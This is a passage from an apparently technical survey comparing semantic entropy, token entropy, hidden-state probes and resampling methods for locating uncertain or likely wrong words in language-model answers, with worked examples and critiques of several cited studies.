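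The ungrouped entropy in both Oxford papers measures the spread over complete sampled answers. None of the baselines is the entropy at each token, which a developer would compute to underline uncertain words. The comparison shows that grouping answers by meaning helps predict whether an answer is wrong, but not how well token entropy would have predicted it.

### One score for a whole answer

Semantic entropy is calculated for a set of sampled answers to a question, not for each token. In the example, the score of 0.72 bits comes from all five answers together. This hardly matters when the answer is one word. But if a model answers "Canberra, which became the capital in 1913 and has about 470,000 people", a high score could reflect uncertainty about the city, the year or the population, so the reader still has to check all three.

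A longer text makes the problem worse, because two samples of the same paragraph seldom agree on everything. Farquhar and colleagues considered regenerating each sentence of a biography and comparing the versions. One version might describe the person's family and the next their profession, so the entropy would reflect the order in which the model presents facts. They chose a longer route:

1. A language model splits the text into separate factual claims.
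2. For each claim, a model writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. The semantic entropy for a question is calculated from the three new answers plus the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

The test used biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of which the researchers found to be false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than two methods that ask GPT-4 whether a claim is true. However, GPT-4 did not provide token probabilities at the time, so the study had no token-based baseline. It therefore cannot show which kind of score is better on long text, where marking the right word would be most useful.

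A score per claim narrows down the doubtful passage, but it can hide which detail is in doubt. Suppose three of the six questions about the claim "She was born in Leeds in 1962" ask about the place and three ask about the year. If all four answers to each place question are Leeds, the entropy for those questions is zero. If the four answers to each year question are all different, the entropy for those questions is 2 bits. The claim's score is the average, 1 bit, but it would also be 1 bit if the answers to every question were evenly split between two options. Separate scores for each question would distinguish the two cases.

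Farquhar and colleagues name poor questions as the main source of errors in the procedure, since some miss the point of the claim. The procedure also takes a lot of computation. It generates 18 new answers for each claim, or about 130 for an average biography in the test, in addition to the calls that extract claims and write questions.

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid repeated sampling, which they estimate takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as generating a single answer. They sampled ten answers to each of many questions and used them to label each question as having high or low semantic entropy. They then trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers its layers compute while processing text. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer per question, and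 training it doesn't require knowing which answers are correct.

For short answers, the probes detected high semantic entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the data. They worked slightly less well on the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. When the researchers added a passage containing the answer to TriviaQA questions, the semantic entropy of Llama-2-7B fell by almost three-quarters, and the probe's estimates also fell.

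These probes predicted wrong answers on unfamiliar data sets better than probes trained directly on correctness, by 2 to 11 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) across models. They did not match the methods that sample ten answers. They also give only one score per answer, which they compute from the model's state at the last token of the question or of the response, regardless of where the doubtful word is.

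### When two answers mean the same

Every version of semantic entropy depends on judging whether two answers are equivalent, and mutual entailment is a strict test. Farquhar and colleagues report a case where it fails. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 answered "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in another. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the algorithm put the answers in separate groups and classified a correct answer as a probable confabulation. The ungrouped entropy gave the right prediction.

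For the biographies, the researchers relaxed the rule so that two answers matched if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. That would put "1998" and "1 October 1998" together, but it can also make the groups depend on the order of the samples. If "1998" comes first, "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998" would both join its group, although they cannot both be right. If one of the full dates comes first, the other starts a new group. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that order can matter even under the strict rule, because the entailment model makes mistakes, though they saw no noticeable effect in practice.

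The same question arises with the words of praise, because "superb" implies "good" but not the reverse. The two words are equivalent if someone asks whether the reviewer liked the film, but not if they ask how much. So "same meaning" has to be relative to the question. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) calls two answers factually equivalent if they give the same fact in reply to the question.

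Hoche and colleagues tested how well existing comparison methods capture this relation. Besides entailment models, researchers use sentence encoders, which turn each text into a vector. They then compare the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Other methods compare the hidden states of the model that wrote the answers. The last column of the table gives the scores of a new encoder that Hoche and colleagues trained to capture the relation.

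| Pair of answers | Same fact? | Existing method | Its mean score | New encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | No | Sentence encoder | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Two sentences with the same ending and different facts | No | Hidden states | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| The shortest and the longest correct answer | Yes | Entailment | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| A full sentence and the bare reference answer | Yes | Entailment | 0.27 | 0.57 |

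In one pair of the first kind, one answer says that Charles Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* and published it in 1859, and the other says the same of Alfred Wallace. Almost every word is the same, so the encoder rates the sentences as nearly identical. A method that grouped them together would hide the model's doubt about who wrote the book. The entailment model has the opposite fault. It gives a low score to the pair made up of "Charles Darwin" and a sentence that adds the year of publication, because the short answer does not entail the year. Separating these answers treats added detail as a disagreement about the facts, and brings back much of the problem that semantic entropy was meant to solve.

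The entailment scores in the table are average probabilities, so they do not show how many pairs the algorithm would group wrongly. Hoche and colleagues also deliberately chose difficult pairs. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 ordinary samples for each data set by hand and found that their entailment model was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and about 95% on CoQA. Its accuracy dropped to 61% at a temperature of 1.5, where many CoQA answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the paragraph. Entailment therefore seems to work on short, well-formed answers and to become unreliable when answers vary widely in length or quality.

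To train the new encoder, Hoche and colleagues sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B and had another model label each one correct or incorrect. They treated two correct answers to the same question as equivalent, and a correct and an incorrect answer as different. The encoder takes the question as input along with the answer, and learns to place equivalent answers close together. It can also match wrong answers that agree. For example, it gave a similarity of 0.98 to two sentences that both name Madrid as the capital of France.

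They then recalculated semantic entropy with the same samples and formula, but with the new encoder in place of the entailment model. Over 18 pairings of models and data sets, some with questions about images, the mean AUROC rose from 0.610 to 0.726. On TriviaQA it rose from 0.577 to 0.840. The method's performance thus depends heavily on how answers are grouped. In the variant that counts samples, raising the cut-off for treating two answers as equivalent from 0.3 to 0.7 also increased the AUROC, from 0.656 to 0.751.

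### The case for token entropy

Token entropy did surprisingly well in the same experiments. Hoche and colleagues averaged the entropy across all positions of a single greedy answer, which is the simplest token-based score. Its mean AUROC was 0.640, compared with 0.610 for semantic entropy with the entailment model, even though semantic entropy used twenty samples.

Token entropy's advantage came from the questions without images. On the three text data sets, token entropy averaged 0.665 and semantic entropy 0.580, while on the three image data sets semantic entropy was ahead, 0.641 to 0.616. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, token entropy even beat semantic entropy with the new encoder, 0.738 to 0.725. On TriviaQA, token entropy scored 0.669 and semantic entropy with the new encoder scored 0.840.

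This does not overturn the 2024 result. Farquhar and colleagues asked for answers of one brief sentence and grouped them with GPT-3.5. Hoche and colleagues used DeBERTa, a smaller entailment model, and set no limit on length, the condition in which entailment works worst. But a developer who uses semantic entropy with an off-the-shelf entailment model may get a worse measure than the average of the token entropies.

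Token entropy also takes much less computation. The model already computes the next-token distributions as it writes its answer, so token entropy needs no extra samples or second model. Hoche and colleagues measured about 0.01 seconds per question for token entropy and 1.18 seconds for semantic entropy with entailment, excluding the time to generate the latter's twenty answers. Token entropy also needs no definition of "same meaning". However, it requires token probabilities, which GPT-6 Astra and several other commercial models do not provide. Discrete semantic entropy requires only the text of repeated answers.

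The strongest argument for token entropy is that it scores each token separately, so it can show where in an answer the uncertainty lies. In the sotorasib example, two answers may differ only in the last letter of "G12C" and "G12D". Semantic entropy can show that the sampled answers differ on the drug's target. Token entropy can mark the letter itself, using a single answer, if the tokeniser makes that letter a separate token.

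Semantic comparison can also help weight tokens when averaging their entropy. The new encoder's hidden states are longer vectors at tokens that matter more for the comparison, and Hoche and colleagues used these lengths as the weights. Mean AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.678, although it fell on HotpotQA. In 232 correct answers to TriviaQA questions, the token with the largest weight was part of the reference answer 72% of the time, compared with 4% for a random token. Because all of these answers were correct, the test doesn't show whether the weights can be used to identify wrong words. Other scores, such as Claim-Conditioned Probability, adjust the token probabilities for meaning.

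The synonym objection also affects only one of the two premises. Merging answers that mean the same thing can lower entropy but cannot raise it, so a model with almost no entropy over complete answers has almost none over their meanings. Synonyms therefore explain why a tool marks words that need no checking and ranks them above words that are really in doubt, but not why a wrong word could have low entropy.

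## At which position the uncertainty appears

A doubtful word can have low entropy because the model has already written it, or something that implies it, earlier in the text. Each next-token distribution is conditioned on all the earlier words, including ones that could easily have been different.

Suppose a model is equally likely to name Oxford or Cambridge as the place where a man studied, and it writes "He studied at Oxford and still lives in Oxford". At the first city name, "Oxford" and "Cambridge" each have a probability of 0.5, so the entropy is 1 bit. At the second, "Oxford" has almost all of the probability, because "still" only makes sense if the city is the same, so the entropy is close to zero. If the model had sampled "Cambridge" first, it would almost certainly have repeated that instead.

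The model receives no new information about the man between the first city name and the second. If he went to Cambridge and stayed there, both names are wrong, but a tool that underlines high-entropy positions would mark only the first.

The chain rule of entropy shows why the second name adds nothing:

$$H(\text{text}) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}[H_t]$$

Here $H_t$ is the token entropy at position $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything the model might have written before that position. If the rest of the sentence is fixed, the model can write only two sentences, so the entropy of the whole text is 1 bit, all of it from the first city name. If the second name added another bit, the total would be 2 bits, as if there were four equally probable sentences. Each choice therefore counts once, at the position where the model makes it.

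An earlier word can also largely determine a later word that doesn't repeat it. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is asked for the British head of state and first writes that the current year is 2021. "Queen Elizabeth" is then nearly certain, so the entropy at the name doesn't reflect any earlier uncertainty about the year.

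### How much of a token's entropy concerns the answer

The entropy at a position can be divided exactly into a part about meaning and a part about wording. Let $T$ be the next token and $M$ the meaning of the finished answer, with everything conditional on the text so far. The mutual information $I(T;M)$ is the average amount by which the token reduces the entropy of the meaning. It is symmetric, so it is also the amount by which the meaning, if we knew it, would reduce the entropy of the token:

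$$I(T;M) = H(M) - H(M \mid T) = H(T) - H(T \mid M)$$

Rearranging the right-hand side gives the division:

$$H(T) = I(T;M) + H(T \mid M)$$

The first term measures how much the next token reveals about the final answer. The second term measures the uncertainty about wording that would remain even if the answer were fixed. For the four words of praise in the film review, the first term is zero and the second term is 2 bits. For the second "Oxford", both terms are close to zero.

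At most positions, the model's prediction is a mixture of possible continuations. For example, after "The capital of Australia is", the word "the" might begin either "the city of Canberra" or "the city of Sydney", with equal probability.

| Next token | Probability | Answer will be Canberra | Answer will be Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Sydney | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| the | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
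| Total | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The token entropy is 1.57 bits. The entropy of the answer, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, is 0.99 bits. If the model writes a city, no uncertainty about the answer remains. If it writes "the", which happens 30% of the time, one bit remains, so an average of 0.30 bits remains after the next token. That token therefore gives 0.99 − 0.30 = 0.69 bits of information about the answer. The other 0.88 of the 1.57 bits are about the wording, mainly whether to name the city immediately or put "the city of" before it.

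If the model does write "the", entropy is highest at that word (1.57 bits). Three tokens later, at the city, it is only 1 bit. A tool that marks only the most uncertain position would mark "the".

*Cola2* (2026), a paper on language models that compress text into a shorter sequence of vectors, uses the same kind of identity. It divides the information the vectors carry about a text into information about the meaning and information about the text once the meaning is fixed. These identities hold for any model, but they don't make the two terms easy to measure. The next-token distribution gives only the total, 1.57 bits. To split it, a developer has to know which answers each token leads to.

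### Semantic entropy cannot exceed the sum of the token entropies

Since grouping answers by meaning cannot raise their entropy, the chain rule also sets a limit on semantic entropy:

$$H(M) \le H(\text{text}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}[H_t]$$

In the Canberra example, the token entropies add up to 1.57 bits if the model names a city immediately and to 2.57 bits if it writes "the city of" first. The weighted average is 1.87 bits. The semantic entropy is 0.99 bits, so the other 0.88 bits come from uncertainty about wording.

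The limit applies to the sum over positions, averaged over the texts the model could write. A single text may fall below it, as "Smith" did in the surname example. The samples and the token entropies must also come from the same distribution, which means the same prompt, temperature and other sampling settings.

If a model's answers differ in meaning from one sample to the next, some token positions must have nonzero entropy. A tool that underlines tokens above an entropy threshold may still miss the disagreement, because one bit of it can be spread over a hundred positions with 0.01 bits each, all too low to underline.

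The results in Mudgal's *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2026) seem to break this limit. Mudgal tested models with 360 million to about a billion parameters on five benchmarks of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. In 32 of 35 combinations of model pair and benchmark, the mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits for both right and wrong answers, and Mudgal concludes that token entropy is "blind" in small models. For example, Qwen2.5-0.5B answered "D" with a token entropy of 0.000 bits when it had to choose the best ending for a passage from HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Five sampled answers to the same question were D, A, B, D and C, giving a semantic entropy of 1.922 bits.

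The stated settings rule out a token entropy of 0.000 alongside the reported semantic entropy. The token entropy is a mean over the response, and 0.000 is rounded, so the true mean was below 0.0005 bits. Responses could be at most 128 tokens long, so the token entropies summed to less than 0.064 bits, about a thirtieth of the semantic entropy. Mudgal also writes that every token in these short answers has a probability above 0.999. But the experiments used top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 95%. A token with a probability of 0.999 would be the only one kept, so all five samples would be identical.

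An unusual response cannot explain the gap, because this model's mean token entropy over all the HellaSwag questions was also 0.000 bits, while its mean semantic entropy on the calibration questions it answered correctly was 1.343 bits. Using only the top twenty candidates cannot explain it either, because letters that turn up this often in five samples would be among those twenty.

The single response and the five samples must therefore have come from different distributions, unless the software contains an error. The prompts may have differed, or the software may have sharpened the distribution far more before calculating entropy than before sampling. The paper gives neither its prompts nor the stage at which it computes entropy, so the cause is unclear. The paper's result is not good evidence that token entropy misses disagreement between samples.

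Mudgal used both measures to decide which questions to pass to a larger model. Passing on questions with high semantic entropy gave the best accuracy of the seven approaches in 13 of the 35 combinations and raised accuracy by up to 50 percentage points. Llama-3.2-1B was the only small model with measurable token entropy, and for that model token entropy matched or beat semantic entropy on all five benchmarks. For Gemma3-1B, semantic entropy was also near zero, because the model kept repeating the same wrong answers. Each test had only 20 to 50 questions, and a method can also improve accuracy just by passing on more questions.

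### Resampling to find the tokens that change the answer

Bigelow and colleagues estimate where each token leads by letting the model continue from it many times. They call a token a forking token if replacing it with another probable token would lead to a very different outcome. Their method, Forking Paths Analysis, has five steps:

1. The model writes one response by greedy decoding. At each position, the researchers record up to ten candidate tokens with a probability of at least 5%.
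2. For every candidate at every position, the model writes 30 continuations.
3. A second model extracts the final answer from each continuation.
4. The answers, weighted by the model's probabilities, give an outcome distribution for each position. It shows how likely each final answer is, given the text up to that point.
5. A statistical model looks for change points, where the outcome distribution shifts abruptly.

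They applied this to GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct on seven tasks, with 30 items per task. The last column of the table, from a second analysis, gives the average chance that a response finishes without sampling any token that would lead to a very different outcome distribution.

| Task | Content | Responses with a change point | Chance of avoiding every fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Whether a coin is still heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
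| LastLetter | Joining the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Multiple-choice word problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k | School arithmetic | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that need several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Short stories with one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

The chances in the last column are low because small risks accumulate. If each of 80 tokens carried a 2% risk of a switch, the chance of no switch would be 20%. Samples can therefore disagree even when no single position stands out. The two analyses also identify different responses, and the correlation between them is about zero.

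In one HotpotQA response, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most probable final answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct, though the model's confidence in it was about 40% at the start. At the 34th token, the model wrote "Mia", and the outcome distribution collapsed to Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. By the end, the model's confidence in this wrong answer was close to 100%. Entropy measured only at the final answer would not show the earlier uncertainty.

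Token entropy would also have helped with a physics question from MMLU, where the correct acceleration was 8.9 and the model wrote 9.8. For the first digit, the model gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" a probability of 29%. The entropy was therefore at least 1.4 bits, so a threshold of 1 bit would have marked the digit that decided the answer.

Some forks are at tokens that a reader is unlikely to check. In a GSM8k problem about electricity, the most probable answer was $3,528 if the model opened a bracket after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by" instead, while the correct answer was 21. Marking the bracket would be justified because the token affects the result, but the reader would learn little from the mark because a bracket cannot be false.

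### Why a fork needs some entropy

Writing an almost certain token cannot change the distribution over final answers much. Suppose the model writes a token with a probability of 0.95. Before it does so, the chance of any final answer is 0.95 times its chance after this token plus 0.05 times its chance after the alternatives. Writing the token can therefore change the chance of that answer by at most 5 percentage points. A jump of 40 points requires a token with a probability of at most 0.6, and so an entropy of at least 0.97 bits.

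This makes one of Bigelow and colleagues' findings hard to interpret. They compared each token's probability with the estimated probability of a change point at that token and found only a slight positive correlation. Many of the most likely change points were at tokens with high probability. If the outcome distributions were exact, a near-certain token could not change them abruptly. The statistical model may have placed some changes one token late, for example on "Sara" instead of "Mia". Others may be noise, since each candidate had only 30 continuations.

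*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) shows that much of the movement in such curves is noise. The study used 1.77 billion tokens to resample answers to 100 MMLU questions from two models with 8 billion parameters. It resampled at every token for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and at every sentence for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. With hundreds of continuations per candidate, the outcome distribution became smooth nearly everywhere, apart from sharp changes at a few forks. The remaining differences between repeated estimates shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, as expected from random sampling alone. The earlier impression that the outcome distribution shifts at almost every token was therefore largely due to small samples.

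Cost is the main obstacle to using resampling in practice. The 2024 method needed about a million tokens for each response, or $2 at GPT-3.5's prices. *Forking Fast* reduces this by estimating where the forks are and pooling samples from neighbouring positions between them. With 30 continuations at every fourth token, pooling was as useful as having 3.3 times as many samples. But it gave no benefit near large forks, which are the positions that matter most, and on the 21 questions with the largest forks it did slightly worse than the raw data. Resampling only every sixteenth token effectively missed the forks. All of the questions were multiple choice.

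### High entropy without a fork

High entropy often doesn't indicate a fork, where the choice of token changes the outcome. Wang and colleagues defined forking tokens by an entropy threshold and didn't resample the outcomes, so the top fifth of tokens by entropy can include positions where only the wording varies.

Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, criticise entropy-based detection of forks because the leading candidates at some high-entropy positions are interchangeable, such as "company" and "company's". They found this in a model they trained to decide whether two numbers in company reports refer to the same fact. Their own test takes the positions with the highest entropy, replaces the token with each of several alternatives, and lets the model finish the response. A position counts as a fork only if enough of the continuations end in a different answer. In one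 response, the positions that passed included the choice between "2024" and "2023" and the choice between "different" and "consistent".

Their test can reject false forks, but it cannot find real ones outside the high-entropy positions it starts with. This limitation is less serious because a large fork must have some entropy. The test also partly supports the emphasis on connecting words. In models that Pang and colleagues trained without first teaching them from human-written explanations, "but", "because" and "if" were still among the most frequent forks after the check on outcomes.

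*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares high-entropy tokens with planning tokens, which set the strategy of a solution. Most planning tokens were in the top 30% by entropy, but fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Most of the other high-entropy tokens reflected variation in phrasing. Tokens outside the plan can still matter, since a digit in a calculation can change the answer, but the results suggest that the high-entropy tokens include most of the important choices along with many unimportant ones.

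### Whether the highest entropy is at the answer

For a factual question, the position of most interest is the commitment step, where the model begins to write the answer itself, such as "Paris" in "The capital of France is Paris". In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested whether entropy can find this step. They asked Qwen3.5-9B, an instruction-tuned model, to answer trivia questions and questions from Google searches in complete sentences. They kept responses that clearly referred to a single answer and marked by hand where that answer began.

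Averaged over 500 responses, entropy peaked at the commitment step. But within individual responses, the position with the highest entropy was the commitment step in only 20% of cases, and within one token of it in 32%. These results are compatible because the other peaks occur at various distances from the answer and flatten out in the average, while the smaller peaks at the answer line up.

The shorter the responses were, the poorer a result 20% is. In a ten-token sentence, a random position would be the commitment step 10% of the time and within one token of it up to 30% of the time. If the sentences were about that short, entropy was better than guessing at finding the exact position but hardly better at coming within one token of it.

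On average, entropy was higher in wrong responses than in right ones at every position around the answer. But at the commitment step, the two groups overlapped substantially, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The probability of the written token was also a weak indicator of wrong responses, with an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.62 at every position and no peak at the answer.

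Token probability detected wrong answers better when the model had to answer immediately. The instruction-tuned models then usually began with the answer itself, so its position was known in advance. Across nine such models from the Qwen and Llama families, the probability of the first token detected wrong answers with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.83. Part of the difficulty with longer responses may therefore be finding the right position, although the two tests also differ in their prompts and in how the researchers selected the responses.

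### Probability on the right answer when the model gives a wrong one

Yeom and colleagues then measured how much probability the right answer had at the commitment step. Because one answer can have several surface forms, they added up the probabilities of the first tokens of all of them:

$$P_{\text{mass}}(t;c) = \sum_{v \in S_c} p(v \mid \text{earlier text})$$

Here $c$ is the answer and $S_c$ is the set of tokens that can begin one of its accepted forms. The researchers took these forms from the data sets' answer keys and added variants with different capitalisation and spacing, so $S_c$ usually contained 12 to 20 tokens.

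In the paper's main example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. At the commitment step, three tokens that begin this answer have probabilities of 0.244 ("Saint"), 0.131 ("C", for "Cathedral") and 0.115 ("St"). Together with a few rarer forms, they total 0.501. The most probable single token is "Mos", which begins a wrong answer and has a probability of 0.312. Greedy decoding selects "Mos" because it compares individual tokens, not the total probability of each answer.

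The entropy at that position is at least about 2.3 bits, of which roughly 0.8 bits come from the split among forms of the right answer. A tool would correctly mark "Mos", but the mark could not show that the model's probabilities favoured another answer. $P_{\text{mass}}$ could not show this in ordinary use either, because calculating it requires the true answer, so it is useful for research but not for detecting errors.

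The main experiment used greedy decoding on 3,000 short questions per model. A wrong answer counted as a commitment failure if the right answer's first tokens had a combined probability of at least 0.2.

| Instruction-tuned model | Wrong answers | Share that were commitment failures | Share that were commitment failures with a wrong first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 16% | 2.9% |
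| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,117 | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 41% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,018 | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 47% | 10.2% |

The share rises with model size in both families, at any cut-off from 0.1 to 0.4. The evidence that larger models "misfire despite knowing the answer", as the paper's subtitle puts it, is weaker than the range of 16% to 47% suggests. In about 80% of commitment failures, the first token matched the right answer and the model went wrong later. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", the probability on "Adam" counts towards Adam Smith, even if the model gave "Smith" almost no chance. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate these cases. The cleaner evidence comes from answers whose first token was wrong, but these are only 3% to 10% of all wrong answers.

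The surface-form explanation also applies to fewer cases than the cathedral example implies. For Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers compared 128 commitment failures with a wrong first token to 840 correct answers that also met the 0.2 cut-off. The most probable form of the right answer had an average probability of 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in the correct answers. According to the paper's appendix, the total probability across all forms of the right answer was almost the same, at about 0.26 and 0.79. The right answer usually had one dominant form in both groups, but that form was less probable in the failures. This conflicts with the main text, which attributes the gap to probability scattered among different forms.

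Scattering matters more in small models and in base models, which have had no instruction tuning. Yeom and colleagues chose the most probable group of equivalent tokens instead of the single most probable token. This corrected 5.7% and 6.7% of the first-token failures in the two largest base models, but only 2.4% and 1.8% in their instruction-tuned versions.

The paper also contradicts itself about the longer responses. Its main text reports that the right answer has an average probability of 0.77 at the commitment step of wrong responses, but an appendix on the same experiment puts it near zero. This conflict does not directly affect the figures on where entropy peaks, because they do not depend on this probability.

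Token entropy detects some kinds of commitment failure more easily than others. If the first token is wrong and the right answer has a probability of at least 0.2, the entropy at that position must be at least 0.72 bits. Instruction tuning pushes such failures towards lower entropy as models grow. In the instruction-tuned Qwen models, the average probability of the wrong first token rose from 0.31 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.57 at 72 billion, while in base models of the same sizes it stayed near 0.3.

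When a wrong answer starts with the same token as the right one, the model chooses between them at a later token. Yeom and colleagues found very low entropy at the second token when it still matched the right answer (0.05 to 0.10 in the two largest instruction-tuned models). They interpret this as a sign that the model has already committed to a wrong phrase. However, if the right answer is George Washington and the model writes "George Washington Carver", the second token is the same in both names, so its low entropy doesn't measure the model's uncertainty about adding "Carver".

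The more relevant cases are those like Adam Levine, where the second token is the first wrong one. In these cases, the average entropy was 3.19 in Qwen3.5-0.8B, 1.72 in Qwen3.5-9B and 0.43 in Qwen2.5-72B. The paper does not state the unit, but even if it used natural logarithms, the last figure is only 0.62 bits. A tool that flags tokens above 1 bit would catch the typical wrong surname from the smallest of these models but miss it from the largest.

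## Missing knowledge, open-ended text and ambiguous requests

High entropy doesn't have to mean that the model lacks knowledge, even when the likely tokens differ in content. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences about a Swedish lake. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", most of the probability should be on "Sweden", so a model that spreads it over several countries probably lacks the fact. After "Vänern is", the sentence could go on to the lake's size, location or fish, so even a model that knew everything about Vänern would have high entropy.

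High entropy can also come from a request that leaves something out. If a user asks "How deep is the lake?" without naming one, the model may split its probability among the depths of several lakes, even if it has learned every depth correctly. The same underline would appear in all three cases, although the reader should look up a country the model is unsure about, can ignore an underline after "Vänern is", and has to name the lake to get a reliable depth.

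### Why entropy cannot separate the causes

Doubt about the country is epistemic, because more knowledge would remove it. The other two cases are aleatoric. No amount of training could reveal which lake the user means, although asking the user could.

Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, define both kinds of uncertainty for a single token. Let $P$ be the model's next-token distribution and $P^*$ the distribution of an ideal model with no gaps in its knowledge. The total uncertainty is the average surprisal under $P$ of tokens drawn from $P^*$, and it has two parts:

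$$-\sum_v P^*(v)\log_2 P(v) = H(P^*) + \mathrm{KL}(P^* \,\|\, P)$$

The entropy of the ideal distribution, $H(P^*)$, is the aleatoric part, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}$, is the epistemic part. The divergence is zero if the two distributions match and grows as they become more different. Token entropy, $H(P)$, does not appear in the equation. Here are three invented cases, with values in bits.

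| Prompt | Ideal probabilities | Model's probabilities | Token entropy | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name Australia's capital | Canberra 1 | Canberra 0.5, Sydney 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flip a fair coin | Heads 0.5, tails 0.5 | Heads 0.5, tails 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flip a fair coin | Heads 0.5, tails 0.5 | Heads 0.999, tails 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 | 3.98 |

The capital and the evenly split coin have the same token entropy for opposite reasons. When the model nearly always picks heads, its token entropy is close to zero even though both kinds of uncertainty are large. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) also concludes that token entropy alone cannot separate the two kinds.

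The distinction matters less for trivia questions with one clear answer. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) treats aleatoric effects as negligible because it uses carefully prepared question sets. That is reasonable for such questions, but good results on them may not carry over to essays and conversations. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) notes that in dialogue and storytelling, one prompt can have many equally valid responses.

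Nobody knows the ideal distribution, so researchers need a substitute. In *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training*, Liu, Benjamin and Zador (2025) randomly switch off parts of a network to create many slightly different versions of the same model. They measure epistemic uncertainty as the entropy of the versions' averaged distribution minus the average entropy of the individual versions. If half the versions are certain of Canberra and half are certain of Sydney, the averaged distribution has an entropy of 1 bit and each version has an entropy of zero, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

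But if every version gives each city a probability of 0.5, the same formula wrongly counts the full bit as aleatoric, even though uncertainty about a capital city comes from missing knowledge. The method therefore detects missing knowledge only when the versions disagree because of it. It also takes a lot of compute, since it can require hundreds of runs. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) states that this kind of measure cannot be estimated in practice for models as large as language models.

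Liu and colleagues looked for substitutes that take less computation, using models from the Gemma, Llama and Phi families. The epistemic measure correlated more strongly with the surprisal of the actual next word in the training text than with token entropy. The aleatoric measure correlated more strongly with entropy, as expected, because it is an average of entropies. Surprisal was therefore the better sign of missing knowledge, but it requires a reference text, which does not exist when a model writes a new answer.

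### A larger model as a stand-in for the truth

Ahdritz and colleagues replaced the ideal distribution with that of a larger model, on the assumption that larger models usually know more. They labelled and classified positions in five steps:

1. Run a small and a large model on the same human-written text and calculate both entropies at each position.
2. Keep the positions where the small model's entropy is between 2 and 3 bits.
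3. Label a position epistemic if the large model's entropy is below 0.2 bits.
4. Label it aleatoric if the large model's entropy is within 0.1 bits of the small model's, and discard the remaining positions.
5. Train a probe to predict the label from the small model's hidden states alone.

The main text came from about 71,600 Wikipedia articles created after the training cutoff of Meta's LLaMA models, because a large model could be certain of a word in an older article just from having memorised the page. The researchers also balanced the labels for each preceding token. Otherwise, a probe could have learned that entropy is usually high after a full stop.

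The table gives AUROCs for linear probes. The researchers trained all the probes on Wikipedia and also tested them on code, European Parliament proceedings and posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

| Small and large model (parameters) | Entropy, Wikipedia | Probe, Wikipedia | Probe, code | Probe, Parliament | Probe, Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 and 30 billion | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
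| LLaMA, 7 and 65 billion | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia, 1.4 and 12 billion | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The small model's entropy is little better than guessing at predicting which words a more knowledgeable model would be certain about, partly because the comparison deliberately uses only positions within a one-bit range of entropy. If two words both have an entropy of 2.5 bits, we can't distinguish them by entropy. We often can by probing the small model's hidden states, and the probes kept much of their accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text.

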